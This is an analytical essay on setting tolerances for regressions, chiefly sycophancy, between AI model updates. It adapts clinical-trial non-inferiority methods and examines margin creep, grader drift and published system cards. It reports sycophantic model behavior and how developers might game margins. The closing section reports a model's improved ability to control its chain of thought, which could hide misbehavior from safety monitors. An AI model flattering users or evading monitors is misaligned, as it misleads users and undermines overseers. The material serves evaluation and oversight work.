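*Care during labor and birth for the prevention of intrapartum-related neonatal deaths* used this method to estimate how much certain kinds of care reduce newborn deaths. Experts received the evidence by email and gave seven estimates. The organizers had decided in advance that a question would count as settled if the middle half of the answers spanned less than 30%. For the other questions, they circulated the results, allowed discussion and asked again.

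Private answers make it harder for one person to dominate. But many panelists may drop out between rounds, and organizers differ on what counts as consensus, according to *An overview of using qualitative techniques to explore and define estimates*.

Agreement in a Delphi panel is also harder to interpret for margins than for factual estimates. Experts estimating a treatment's effect on newborn deaths can get closer to the true value by sharing evidence. A margin depends partly on values, so panelists who converge on one may have learned something or may simply have given in. A developer should therefore publish the first-round answers as well as the last.

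### Surveys

A survey can reach more people than a panel. In *The choice of the noninferiority margin in clinical trials*, Gayet-Ageron, Agoritsas and colleagues (2015) described two hypothetical studies, with randomly varied details, to 364 trial researchers. They asked for the largest loss of effectiveness that would be clinically negligible or, in a superiority version, the smallest important loss.

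The researchers gave smaller numbers for a negligible loss than for an important one, as the European Medicines Agency would expect. They also chose smaller margins when the outcome was death, when fewer patients were at risk to begin with, and when the new treatment's advantage was lower cost instead of fewer side effects. If people judge language models the same way, they will accept a smaller increase in sycophancy when an update's only benefit is that it is cheaper to run.

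Another approach is to propose a margin and ask people whether they accept it. Pong, Fowler and colleagues (2022), in *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results*, showed each of 106 doctors and pharmacists one of nine invented trial summaries. In every summary, critically ill children with a bloodstream infection died more often after 7 days of antibiotics than after 14, but the difference was within the trial's margin. Pong and colleagues then asked whether the result justified the shorter treatment.

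| Margin for extra deaths | Accepted the shorter treatment |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| 10 points | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| 20 points | 17 of 39 (44%) |

On these figures, the largest margin that most respondents would accept is between 10 and 20 points. But their answers may reflect how people read trial reports more than how many deaths they would tolerate. Mortality with the longer treatment was 5%, 10% or 15%, so a 20-point margin would allow mortality to more than double in every case, and 44% still accepted the result. Some may have relied on the trial's conclusion that the shorter treatment was non-inferior.

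The form of the question also seems to influence people's answers. Baseline mortality did not significantly affect the answers Pong and colleagues received, but the trial researchers who named their own limits allowed larger losses at higher baseline risks. Pong and colleagues suggest that the question format and the respondents' different professions could both explain this difference. A developer could try both formats on similar groups of people before relying on either.

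### Discrete-choice experiments

People may find it easier to choose between two options than to name a limit. In a *discrete-choice experiment*, people make a series of such choices, and researchers use the choices to infer how much of one thing people would give up for another.

*Preferences of Treatment Strategies among Women with Low-Risk DCIS and Oncologists* (Byng, Retèl and colleagues, 2021) used this method with 172 patients and 30 oncologists in the Netherlands. DCIS is a growth of abnormal cells in the milk ducts that can become invasive breast cancer. Doctors usually remove it, but trials are testing whether monitoring is safe enough for low-risk cases.

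Using published studies and expert advice, Byng and colleagues chose three features that might affect a decision: the treatment, the time between check-ups, and the risk of invasive cancer in the same breast within 10 years (5%, 10% or 15%). They combined these into 36 choices between two hypothetical strategies, and each person made 12 of them. A statistical model then assigned each feature a value, called its *utility*, that best explained the choices. For options A and B with total utilities $U_A$ and $U_B$,

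$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}$$

The largest acceptable extra risk is the amount that exactly cancels the benefit of avoiding surgery:

$$\text{largest acceptable extra risk} = \frac{\text{utility gained by avoiding surgery}}{\text{utility lost per extra point of risk}}$$

For the patients, this came to 11.2 percentage points. Starting from 5%, that is a risk of 16.2%, slightly higher than any risk the patients had seen in the experiment. The figure is also sensitive to small errors, because the calculation divides by the weight the patients gave to risk, which was small. Risk accounted for 14% of the importance in the patients' choices and 50% in the oncologists', so a panel of oncologists would probably have set a much stricter limit. But about 77% of the patients had already decided against surgery, so they don't represent all women with the condition.

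A developer could ask users to choose between pairs of hypothetical assistants that differ in sycophancy and in how many coding tasks they solve. Suppose each extra point of sycophancy lowers a user's utility by 0.2, and solving 10 more tasks in every 100 raises it by 0.3. Users would then accept up to 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 points of extra sycophancy for that improvement. Without an improvement the limit is zero, so this method can only produce a margin for an update with a stated benefit.

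Users might also prefer the more sycophantic assistant, as they did when OpenAI tested its April 2025 update. The experiment should therefore describe the behavior in plain words, such as "tells you your plan is good when it isn't", rather than ask people to rate sample answers that may flatter them.

### Combining seven answers

Suppose the developer in the running example asks seven panelists for the largest regression they would accept, and they answer 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 3 points. Someone who accepts 2 points would also accept 1, so the developer can count how many people accept each possible margin. Write $x_i$ for panelist $i$'s limit and $q$ for the share of the panel that has to agree. The margin is then

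$$m_q = \text{the largest } m \text{ for which at least a share } q \text{ of the panel has } x_i \ge m$$

Setting $q$ to 50% gives the median, and setting it to 100% gives the strictest answer. A supermajority rule falls in between. *Expert consensus on the management of peripheral neuropathy in patients with lymphoma*, a Delphi study of cancer care, required at least 70% agreement, which here means five of the seven panelists.

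| Rule | Margin | Panelists who accept it | Prompts per model for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 point | 4 of 7 | about 10,000 |
| At least 70% | 0.5 points | 6 of 7 | about 40,000 |
| Strictest answer | 0.25 points | 7 of 7 | about 160,000 |

The candidate fails under all three rules because its interval reaches 1.6 points. It would pass only with the limits that the two most lenient panelists named.

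Real patients can disagree just as widely. SOLARIO, a trial of shorter antibiotic treatment for bone and joint infections, allowed up to 10 extra treatment failures per 100 patients. According to *Short or Long Antibiotic Regimes in Orthopaedics (SOLARIO)*, 9 of 16 patient representatives would accept an 80% chance of cure instead of 90% to avoid four weeks of severe side effects. That majority satisfies the median rule but not a 70% rule. Four would not accept even a drop from 99% to 98%. Satisfying them would have required a margin below 1 point and, with a 10% failure rate, more than about 19,000 patients per group.

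The rules also differ in how well they protect a minority at special risk. Suppose the panelist who answered 0.25 speaks for users in crisis, who account for 1% of the relevant conversations. Under the median rule, the margin would still be 1 point even if this panelist had answered zero. The 70% rule protects a minority of three panelists, but not one or two. Only the strictest-answer rule lets a single representative block a wider margin. However, it gives the same power to a panelist who misunderstood the question, and one answer of zero would stop nearly every update.

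Even the strictest answer does little to protect these users, because the overall rate can hide a large regression in their 1% of conversations. The separate test for vulnerable users described earlier would protect them better, with a margin set mostly by people who know what such users go through. For the general margin, the 70% rule seems a reasonable compromise, because four out of seven people is a thin majority for a decision that affects everyone.

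Seven answers are also weak evidence of what users in general would accept. If the panelists were a random sample of users, a 95% confidence interval for the median limit among all users would cover the panel's whole range, from 0.25 to 3 points. Sidi, Stockton and Harel (2024) propose treating the margin as missing information and surveying representative experts to recover it. A larger survey would give a more precise median, but respondents would still disagree, because people who accept different amounts of flattery may all understand the evidence equally well.

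### Whether benefits justify a wider margin

Panelists might accept more sycophancy from an update that also makes the model much better at writing code. Drug regulators and public health trial researchers disagree about whether a margin should reflect a treatment's other benefits.

The European Medicines Agency does not accept a wider margin for benefits that a sponsor merely expects. It advises sponsors to test for an important benefit with a separate outcome measure. Prescrire (2024), a French drug bulletin, wants stricter rules. It would allow non-inferiority trials for approval only in rare cases where robust data already suggest that the new drug is less toxic or more convenient.

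According to Quartagno and colleagues, the margin in trials with a public-health aim reflects the value of the new treatment's other advantages. One ethical argument for this is that a cancer treatment that might be slightly worse at preventing recurrence or death should offer patients some health advantage in return. *The Need for Combined Assessment of Multiple Outcomes in Noninferiority Trials* makes this argument and adds that trial designs rarely take such advantages into account.

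Tweed and colleagues argue that the margin should depend on whether the new treatment will be an extra option or will replace the old one. Their main example is BLISTER, a trial in bullous pemphigoid, a blistering skin disease. The trial compared doxycycline, an antibiotic, with steroids, which control the blisters better but are more toxic. A panel of clinicians said how much less effective doxycycline could be if it reduced deaths by 1 or 10 percentage points:

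| Use of doxycycline | Acceptable loss if deaths fall by 1 point | Acceptable loss if deaths fall by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| An alternative to steroids | 45 points | 55 points |
| A replacement for steroids | 15 points | 25 points |

The investigators chose a single margin of 37 percentage points. The share of patients whose blisters were controlled was 18.6 points lower with doxycycline, with a 90% confidence interval from 11.1 to 26.1. Doxycycline passed because the upper end of the interval was below the margin, but that upper end was just above 25 points, the most that the panel would accept for a replacement.

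Most model updates replace the incumbent as the default for everyone, so by the BLISTER panel's reasoning they need a stricter margin than a model that users can choose alongside it. Users also can't return to a model the developer has withdrawn, whereas patients who did badly on doxycycline could switch to steroids.

Suppose the candidate in the running example is better at coding. The panel has set a margin of 1 point for updates with no such benefit. Under the European approach, that margin still applies, so the candidate fails on sycophancy. The developer could release it only as an open exception based on a proven coding gain.

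Under the approach of Tweed and colleagues, the panel could agree in advance on a margin for each possible benefit. It might accept 2 points of extra sycophancy if the update solves 10 more coding tasks in every 100, and proportionally less for smaller gains:

$$m = 1 + 0.1\,g \quad \text{for } 0 \le g \le 10$$

where $g$ is the coding gain in percentage points. To be cautious, the developer reads $g$ at the lower end of its confidence interval. If the coding test shows a gain of between 4 and 8 points, the margin is 1.4 points and the candidate fails. With a gain of between 7 and 11 points, the margin is 1.7 and it passes. Tweed and colleagues say that whoever analyzes the benefits should not have access to the main results. Here, that means measuring the coding gain and fixing the margin before anyone sees the sycophancy scores.

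The two approaches are closer than they seem, since only a measured benefit counts under this formula. The formula also prevents the developer from deciding after the test how much sycophancy a coding gain is worth. But the value of a benefit can change. In a trial of chemotherapy for testicular cancer, investigators were willing to accept more recurrences in exchange for fewer side effects. Then a new anti-nausea drug made the standard treatment easier to tolerate, and evidence emerged that recurrences after the experimental treatment were harder to manage. While the trial was still running, the clinicians lowered the number of extra recurrences they would accept.

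For a default model, the fixed margin is safer. Nearly every update improves something, so a developer that could widen the margin for any improvement would rarely have to use the stricter one. Also, the patients in BLISTER who faced the risk were the ones who could benefit, whereas a model update may help programmers while making responses worse for people seeking personal advice. A formula like the one above is more suitable when users can choose the new model themselves.

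### How trials justify their margins

Attard, Totton and colleagues (2022), in *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, surveyed the teams behind 41 non-inferiority trials. Twenty-four of the teams had asked for opinions on the margin, typically from about 14 people. Fourteen of these asked directly, two used trade-off methods and one used the Delphi method. Only four asked patients. About a fifth of respondents were "completely unconfident" that their margin reflected patients' views.

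In 18 of the 41 trials, the feasible sample size also helped to determine the margin. However, the researchers surveyed by Gayet-Ageron and colleagues did not choose wider margins for hypothetical trials in which patients were hard to recruit. Practical limits may matter more when researchers plan a real trial.

These figures come from teams that chose to answer a survey about margins, so other trials may have done less. Attard and colleagues cite an earlier review that judged the margin too wide in 75% of non-inferiority trials, and say published reports often don't make clear how investigators chose it. A commentary on one trial of treatments for panic disorder, *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs. Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing*, criticizes the investigators for saying only that clinical experts had determined several of the margins. Readers can't tell how many experts there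 were, what they were asked or whether they disagreed.

In its comments on the agency's plans, *Concept paper for the Development of a Guideline on Non-Inferiority* (2024), the European drug industry federation EFPIA asked for examples of how to justify a margin when there is no standard one, as in weight loss. The agency's later draft describes what a justification should consider, but its worked numerical example covers only margins based on placebo trials.

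### When the developer sets its own margin

A developer benefits from a wide margin because more of its updates pass and it needs fewer prompts to test them. Schumi and Wittes point out that this incentive is specific to non-inferiority trials. A superiority trial that is too small will probably fail to show a benefit, but in a non-inferiority trial the sponsor can make up for a small sample by widening the margin.

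A panel does not remove this conflict if the developer selects its members. In the running example, replacing one of the panelists who answered 0.5 with someone who would accept 2 points raises the margin under the 70% rule from 0.5 points to 1. Replacing both raises the median from 1 to 2 points, and the candidate passes. The developer could do this by inviting more people who build products and fewer who treat patients, without pressuring anyone or misreporting an answer.

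The problem is worse when panelists see the results first, because even an honest panelist may find it hard to ignore which margins would let the candidate pass. OVIVA's investigators faced a milder version of this problem when they chose their final margin after learning the overall failure rate.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results can greatly increase error rates. Suppose the incumbent's true sycophancy rate is 5% and the candidate's is 7%. With 4,000 prompts per model and a margin of 1 point fixed in advance, the candidate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If the developer can look at the results and then adopt the most lenient panelist's limit of 3 points, the candidate passes almost half the time.

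Drug sponsors sometimes try to rescue a failed superiority trial by arguing afterwards that the new drug is at least non-inferior. The European Medicines Agency says this is rarely acceptable, partly because the sponsor probably won't have set a suitable margin beforehand. A draft guideline recommends specifying both aims in advance if non-inferiority would be enough for approval. Similarly, a developer who trains an update to reduce sycophancy and finds no clear reduction might then describe the update as no worse than the incumbent, but that claim would need a margin set before the test.

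*Advance registration* lets others check when the margin was set. Before testing begins, the developer files the margin, the prompt set, the statistical test and the number of candidates with an outside body. Others can then see if the developer changes the margin or switches to an easier test. If the developer must also register every result, it can't publish only the tests its models passed.

Registration works less well for language models than for drugs, because a developer can privately test a candidate in an afternoon and then register a margin that fits the results. Hiding a drug trial with thousands of patients would be much harder. The developer could reduce this problem by registering one margin for all of the coming year's updates before training any of them. An outside tester could also keep the test prompts secret until the developer has registered the margin.

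A developer could let others examine the judgment by disclosing the panelists' backgrounds and payments, the briefing, the exact question, every answer and the rule for combining them. With all seven answers, a reader who thinks four out of seven is too thin a majority could work out that a 70% rule gives a margin of 0.5 points. But readers still wouldn't know how other people would have answered, and neither disclosure nor registration makes an overly wide margin acceptable. Having an outside body select the panel and write the briefing would address the conflict of interest more directly.

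## How small regressions add up over successive updates

Even a well-justified margin set by an independent panel limits only one update at a time. Suppose the developer in the running example releases an update every month, compares each one with the version before it, and each truly raises the sycophancy rate by half a point. Every update is within a 1-point margin, but after a year the rate has gone from 5% to 11%. A relative margin can allow even more. If twelve updates each raise the rate by almost the full 20% that a ratio of 1.2 permits, the final rate is close to

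$$5\% \times 1.2^{12} \approx 45\%$$

The margin curve described earlier, which limits each increase to 20% or 2 points, would still let the rate reach about 26%. Deterioration that builds up over successive updates, each within its margin, is called *margin creep*, or *bio-creep* in medicine.

Testing on more prompts doesn't prevent margin creep. A candidate that is truly half a point worse passes a test with a 1-point margin about 17% of the time with 4,000 prompts per model, and about 90% of the time with 42,000. Larger tests reject regressions beyond the margin more reliably, but they also pass more of the smaller ones.

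Creep requires most updates to move the rate in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by half a point, the total change after twelve updates would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Sycophancy probably doesn't follow this pattern, because training on user feedback can keep pushing it upward, as OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests.

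### Creep in drug trials

In medicine, the worry is that a series of slightly weaker drugs will end with one that doesn't work. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials to see how often this would happen. In the first trial, patients on placebo had 1.5 times the event rate of patients on the drug. In each of the ten non-inferiority trials that followed, a new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's estimated effect over placebo. A drug counted as ineffective if the placebo event rate was 1.1 times its own or less.

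Creep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial (the constancy assumption). In the worst setting, 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug. That rose to as much as 16% when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%.

These results are less reassuring for language models. A drug counted as ineffective only if it had lost about three quarters of the original effect on the logarithmic scale. Each test also used an estimate of the comparator's effect that traced back to the first placebo trial, whereas a fixed 1-point margin has no link to the original model. Most of the simulations drew new drugs from a fixed pool, so a weak comparator did not make the next drug weaker. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson made new drugs slightly weaker on average than the current standard, the share of chains in which an ineffective drug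 was approved rose from zero to 23% in one setting. Model updates are closer to this case, because developers often build a candidate from the incumbent or its training recipe.

How much a margin protects against creep also depends on which candidates reach the test. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 real trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. In their main scenario, they assumed that 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the comparator, if only slightly. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were truly worse. When they assumed that half of the new treatments were worse, the average share among those that passed was 36%.

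In the running example, suppose that candidates are on average half a point worse than the incumbent, with a standard deviation of half a point, and the developer releases those that pass the 1-point test. With 10,000 prompts per model, about 43% pass, and each release raises the rate by about 0.11 points on average. With 100,000 prompts per model, about 73% pass, and the average increase is about 0.28 points. Over twelve releases, the rate would rise by about 1.3 points with 10,000 prompts and 3.3 points with 100,000.

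Medical devices, like language models, come in successive versions. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that small losses can add up when manufacturers test each generation of stents or heart valves only against the previous one. Many of the reviewed trials had relative margins above 1.5, and three successive increases by a factor of 1.5 would more than triple the original event rate.

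### Approval policies for medical software

In 2019, the FDA proposed letting companies update AI-based medical software under a plan approved in advance, without a separate review of every change. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules that such a plan might use. They scored disease-detection software on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

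In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles with each proposal. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the model before it, but after two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower. A language model could deteriorate in the same way if one update increased sycophancy while reducing hallucination and the next did the reverse.

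In a second simulation, the proposed models first improved, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average final sensitivity in both simulations. Specificity was almost the same.

| Policy | Updates approved in the first simulation | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, improving then fluctuating proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0 | 78.8% | 69.7% |
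| Compare with the last approved model | 8.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 1.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved models, limiting the number of bad approvals | 1.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Compare with all approved models, limiting bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 0.9 | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, sensitivity fell by about 7 points when each update was compared only with the last approved model, even though every update had to improve on one measure. A developer whose gate requires no improvement would have even less protection.

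Comparing with the first model prevented most of this loss, but it did badly in the second simulation. Once the software had improved well beyond the first model, later versions could lose much of the improvement and still pass. Comparing with every approved model worked in both cases. A candidate within the margin of every approved model is also within the margin of the best one, so losses can't accumulate from one update to the next.

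### How the two methods spend their error allowance

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with *any* model approved before it. A slow decline therefore eventually counts as an error, even if no single step is too large. Let $B$ be the number of bad approvals in a recent window of time and $K$ the number of new *benchmarks*, approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark. The two error rates are

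$$\text{bad approval count} = \mathbb{E}[B] \qquad\qquad \text{bad approval ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[B]}{\mathbb{E}[1+K]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value. The simulations limited each to 0.2 over a window of 15 time points.

The first method divides the 0.2 among the proposals tested within a window. Each test uses part of it, and that part becomes available again when the test is old enough to drop out of the window. Dividing the 0.2 evenly among 15 proposals gives each one an error rate of about 1.3%. The window has to be finite because otherwise the used parts would never become available again, and eventually no proposal could pass.

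The second method also raises the allowance for bad approvals each time it identifies a new benchmark. After three proven improvements, it allows about $0.2 \times (1+3) = 0.8$ expected bad approvals instead of 0.2. A false benchmark would raise the allowance without justification, so the method also limits the ratio of false benchmarks. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar models.

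Both methods test a candidate against the approved models from oldest to newest and stop at the first failure. Because the candidate must pass every comparison, each one can use the full error rate assigned to that proposal, without splitting it among the comparisons.

The extra caution slows improvement somewhat. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged about 75% to 76% over the whole simulation with the two methods and 77% when each proposal was compared only with the last model. Neither method was reliable when the ranking of old and new models kept changing. In that simulation, the first method ended with a model that scored 63%, while the original model would have scored 77%. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a full expert review every couple of years, because indefinite strict error control would block too many improvements.

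### Adding a cumulative limit

A developer can set a cumulative limit alongside the margin for each update. It keeps a *fixed reference version*, an older model or its recorded rate, and requires each candidate to pass two tests:

$$p_C - p_I < m \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_C - p_R < M$$

where $p_R$ is the reference version's rate and $M$ is the cumulative limit. The next table uses a margin of 1 point, a cumulative limit of 2 points, and 40,000 prompts per model. The reference rate is 5%, and each update truly adds half a point.

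| Update | True rate | Chance of passing the 1-point test | Chance of passing the 2-point cumulative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 83% | 86% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 81% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 78% | almost zero |

The cumulative test stops the increase at the fourth update, while the per-update test alone would probably let it continue. The limit of 2 points needs to be justified as much as the margin does, and stakeholders could set both at once. The cumulative test also blocks harmless updates when the rate is near the limit. If the incumbent's rate is 6.9%, the developer can't easily show that an equally good candidate is below 7%. The developer then has to reduce sycophancy before releasing another update, which is reasonable if 7% is the most that users should accept.

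China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, already uses a fixed reference. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a company that retrains its software on new data has to compare it with the last registered version and register the update if performance differs significantly. The comparison therefore includes all the small changes made since the last registration. But a small test set is less likely to show a significant difference, so a company that uses one is less likely to have to register.

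Feng and colleagues showed in their second simulation that a fixed reference also becomes less useful as the model improves. If a fix lowers the sycophancy rate from 5% to 3%, a limit of 2 points above the original version would still let the rate rise to 7%. The developer can prevent this by moving the reference to the new version once it has proved significantly better than the old reference. Passing a non-inferiority test is not enough to move the reference, since a slightly worse version can pass.

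Suppose that after this fix, each update again adds half a point. The rules set these ceilings:

| Rule | Ceiling on the true rate |
|---|---|
| Within 1 point of the last version | none (9% after twelve updates) |
| Also within 2 points of the original version | 7% |
| Also within 2 points of a reference that moves after proven improvement | 5% |
| Within 1 point of every earlier version | 4% |

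The moving reference seems the best default. The last rule is stricter, but it requires more comparisons and doesn't allow two small regressions in a row. A developer who wants the cumulative limit to equal the per-update margin can get almost the same protection by setting $M$ to 1 point with a moving reference.

### Why limiting false passes is not enough

Another approach is to control the errors over the whole series of updates. If twelve candidates each have a true regression equal to the margin and a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%. In DISCERN, the protocol that saves labels by checking only disagreements, Balachandran gives the whole series a single error budget. The $k$th update receives a share proportional to $1/k^2$. With a total budget of 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the twelfth about 0.02%. The shares never total more than 5%,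 however many updates follow, and the number of labels needed grows only slowly as the shares shrink.

This schedule gives 95% confidence that no update whose regression reaches the tolerance will ever pass. Balachandran says that it "rules out bio-creep in the family-wise sense", but regressions smaller than the tolerance can still add up. Twelve updates that each add half a point are all within a 1-point tolerance, so passing them is correct and doesn't count against that guarantee, yet together they raise the rate by 6 points, to 11%.

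A budget of less than 1 point per update limits the total increase over twelve updates to less than 12 points. To keep the total below 2 points this way, the developer would have to reduce the tolerance to a sixth of a point per update. An ordinary non-inferiority test with that margin needs about 360,000 prompts per model. A direct comparison with the reference version, using a 2-point limit, needs only about 2,500 prompts per model if the candidate is as good as the reference.

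An error budget is still useful alongside a cumulative limit, because a developer that keeps submitting candidates at the limit will eventually have one pass by chance. Dividing a single budget among all the cumulative tests would keep that probability small.

### Old models and new prompts

A cumulative limit works only if the developer can still compare new models with the reference version. Drug researchers face a similar problem when the original placebo trials are decades old. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the original comparator's placebo trials, not just on its results in a later comparison. Testing all the options together is better still. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* points out that testing every length of antibiotic course in one trial avoids the creep that can occur when each new trial tests a slightly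 shorter course.

A developer can do the same by running the reference, the incumbent and the candidate on one set of prompts. It should therefore keep the reference model's weights and the software needed to run them, even after withdrawing the model from users. An outside tester who uses a company's hosted models can't keep either and may lose access to the reference at any time.

Without the reference model, the developer has only its recorded rate. A rate of 5.0% measured on 4,000 prompts has a 95% interval from about 4.3% to 5.7%. If the true rate was 4.4%, a limit of 7%, set 2 points above the recorded rate, allows an increase of 2.6 points. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found a similar effect in simulated chains of drug trials. The first trial overestimated the original drug's effect by more in chains that eventually approved an ineffective drug than in the other chains. A developer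 should measure its reference on far more prompts than it uses for a routine update, because any error in the reference rate affects every later decision.

Adding up the differences measured at each update gives a less precise estimate of the total change than comparing the first and latest models directly. With 4,000 fresh prompts per model each time, each difference has a margin of error of about 1 point. The sum of twelve independent differences has a margin of about 3.3 points, which is too large to check a 2-point limit.

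If the developer changes the prompts, the reference version's recorded rate is no longer directly comparable with new results. If the developer can still run the reference, it can measure that version on the new prompts and continue as before. Otherwise, it has to infer the reference's rate from a model that it has run on both sets. Suppose the reference scored 5% on the old prompts, and the incumbent scores 6% on the old prompts and 9% on the new ones. The reference would score 8% on the new prompts if the difference between the models is the same on both sets, or 7.5% if the ratio is the same. The developer should choose between these assumptions before testing the next candidate, since half a percentage point in the reference rate could decide whether that candidate passes.

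### When the grader changes

An automated grader is often a language model too, and a new version of it may judge the same answers differently, which could hide a year of small regressions that each stayed within the margin. Suppose the old grader catches 80% of sycophantic answers and the new one catches 60%, while both wrongly flag 1% of non-sycophantic answers. If the true sycophancy rate rises from 5% to 6.5% over the same period, the measured rate falls from 4.95% to 4.84%.

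*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested how much graders change between versions. Twelve language models each graded 977 Portuguese school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For five pairs of older and newer models, the study tested whether agreement with human scores changed by less than 0.02 on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It used an *equivalence test*, a two-sided version of the non-inferiority test, which required the whole confidence interval for the change to lie between −0.02 and 0.02.

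| Version change | Shift in average score | 90% interval for the change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to 0.030 |

None of the five grader changes met the bound. Agreement clearly changed in four of them, though the Opus update missed the bound by only 0.001. The fifth result, for Llama, was inconclusive. All five changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain, some upward and others downward, so a developer can't assume that newer graders are stricter. The models ran on a hosted service, so changes to the service may have contributed to the shifts. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the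 study.

A developer can repair the comparison by rescoring the reference version's stored answers with the new grader. If the new grader labels 4.2% of those answers sycophantic instead of 5%, the reference rate becomes 4.2%, and the developer compares it with the candidate's rate under the same grader. This works even if the reference model is no longer available, as long as the prompts have not changed.

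Rescoring can also detect a change in the grader. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the grader would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. A yes-or-no label for a rare behavior contains much less information than a score out of 1,000. A model with a 5% sycophancy rate gives, on average, only one sycophantic answer in 20. If two graders disagree on 2% of 4,000 stored answers, the developer can measure the shift in the measured rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

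Scoring old answers again makes the two rates comparable, but people have to label some of the answers to show which grader is right. In the essay study, adjusting each grader with 100 essays scored by people removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average. But the typical error in individual scores fell only from 191 points to 160, because the graders still disagreed with people about particular essays.

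An adjustment can also stop working when the text being graded changes. Five of the eleven graders that Sunkavalli tested on both Portuguese and English essays were noticeably stricter or more lenient on one set than the other. A grader could likewise catch an old model's blunt flattery but miss a newer model's subtler flattery. People should therefore label some stored answers from each recent version as well as from the reference.

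## How release gates set their tolerances in practice

OpenAI's release documents offer little help to a developer looking for a sycophancy margin to copy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's flagship model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on behaviors ranging from unsafe answers to deception in coding tasks. But its sections on safe answers, robustness, health, hallucination and alignment name no increase that would have blocked the release. The *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, refers to alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, but it gives no passing threshold either. Anthropic and Google may set their limits differently.

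### How OpenAI describes regressions

OpenAI often describes a worse score as not statistically significant. It says this about GPT-6 Astra's responses to hateful requests that combine text and images, and about responses on extremism from GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. If OpenAI used significance as its gate, it would be applying the "no detected harm" rule, with sampling noise as the anchor.

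The card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, shows why the number of prompts matters when judging whether a regression is real. OpenAI judged that model "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking and wrote that regressions were not significant "for most categories", which implies that at least one was. GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 on extremism, while the other three models in the table scored 1.000. If the test had 40 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed three and the others failed none, a difference that could easily be chance. If it had 400 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed 30, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

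OpenAI may base its decisions partly on grounds it doesn't publish. The company calls its published evaluations "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

Sometimes OpenAI explains a regression after finding it. GPT-5.5 scored low on hate, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 on HealthBench, a public test of health answers, against 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the new model's answers were about 45% shorter and so covered fewer of the details that earn points. The scores included a correction for length, but OpenAI had not calibrated it for answers that short. OpenAI also considers HealthBench less informative than a newer version for clinicians, on which GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than its predecessor.

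Both explanations are plausible. But a developer that checks a test for flaws only when its model scores badly will excuse some real regressions and never question a good result. It can avoid this by deciding beforehand which tests count and how to correct for length, and by checking a sample of good scores as closely as the bad ones.

The choice of prompts can also favor the new model. OpenAI builds many of its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its hallucination test uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each flatter on 5% of ordinary prompts, but on different ones. A test built from the incumbent's failures would record flattery far more often for the incumbent than for the candidate. Even a candidate that flattered on 10% of ordinary prompts could look like an improvement. The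 Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. If those figures come from the test based on user reports, this effect may explain some of the drop.

### A regression that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite one large regression that it considered important. OpenAI's safety monitors look for signs of misbehavior in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model that can control how it writes this reasoning may be able to hide something from the monitors. OpenAI tested this ability with instructions such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, Astra's chain of thought also contained less evidence of misbehavior.

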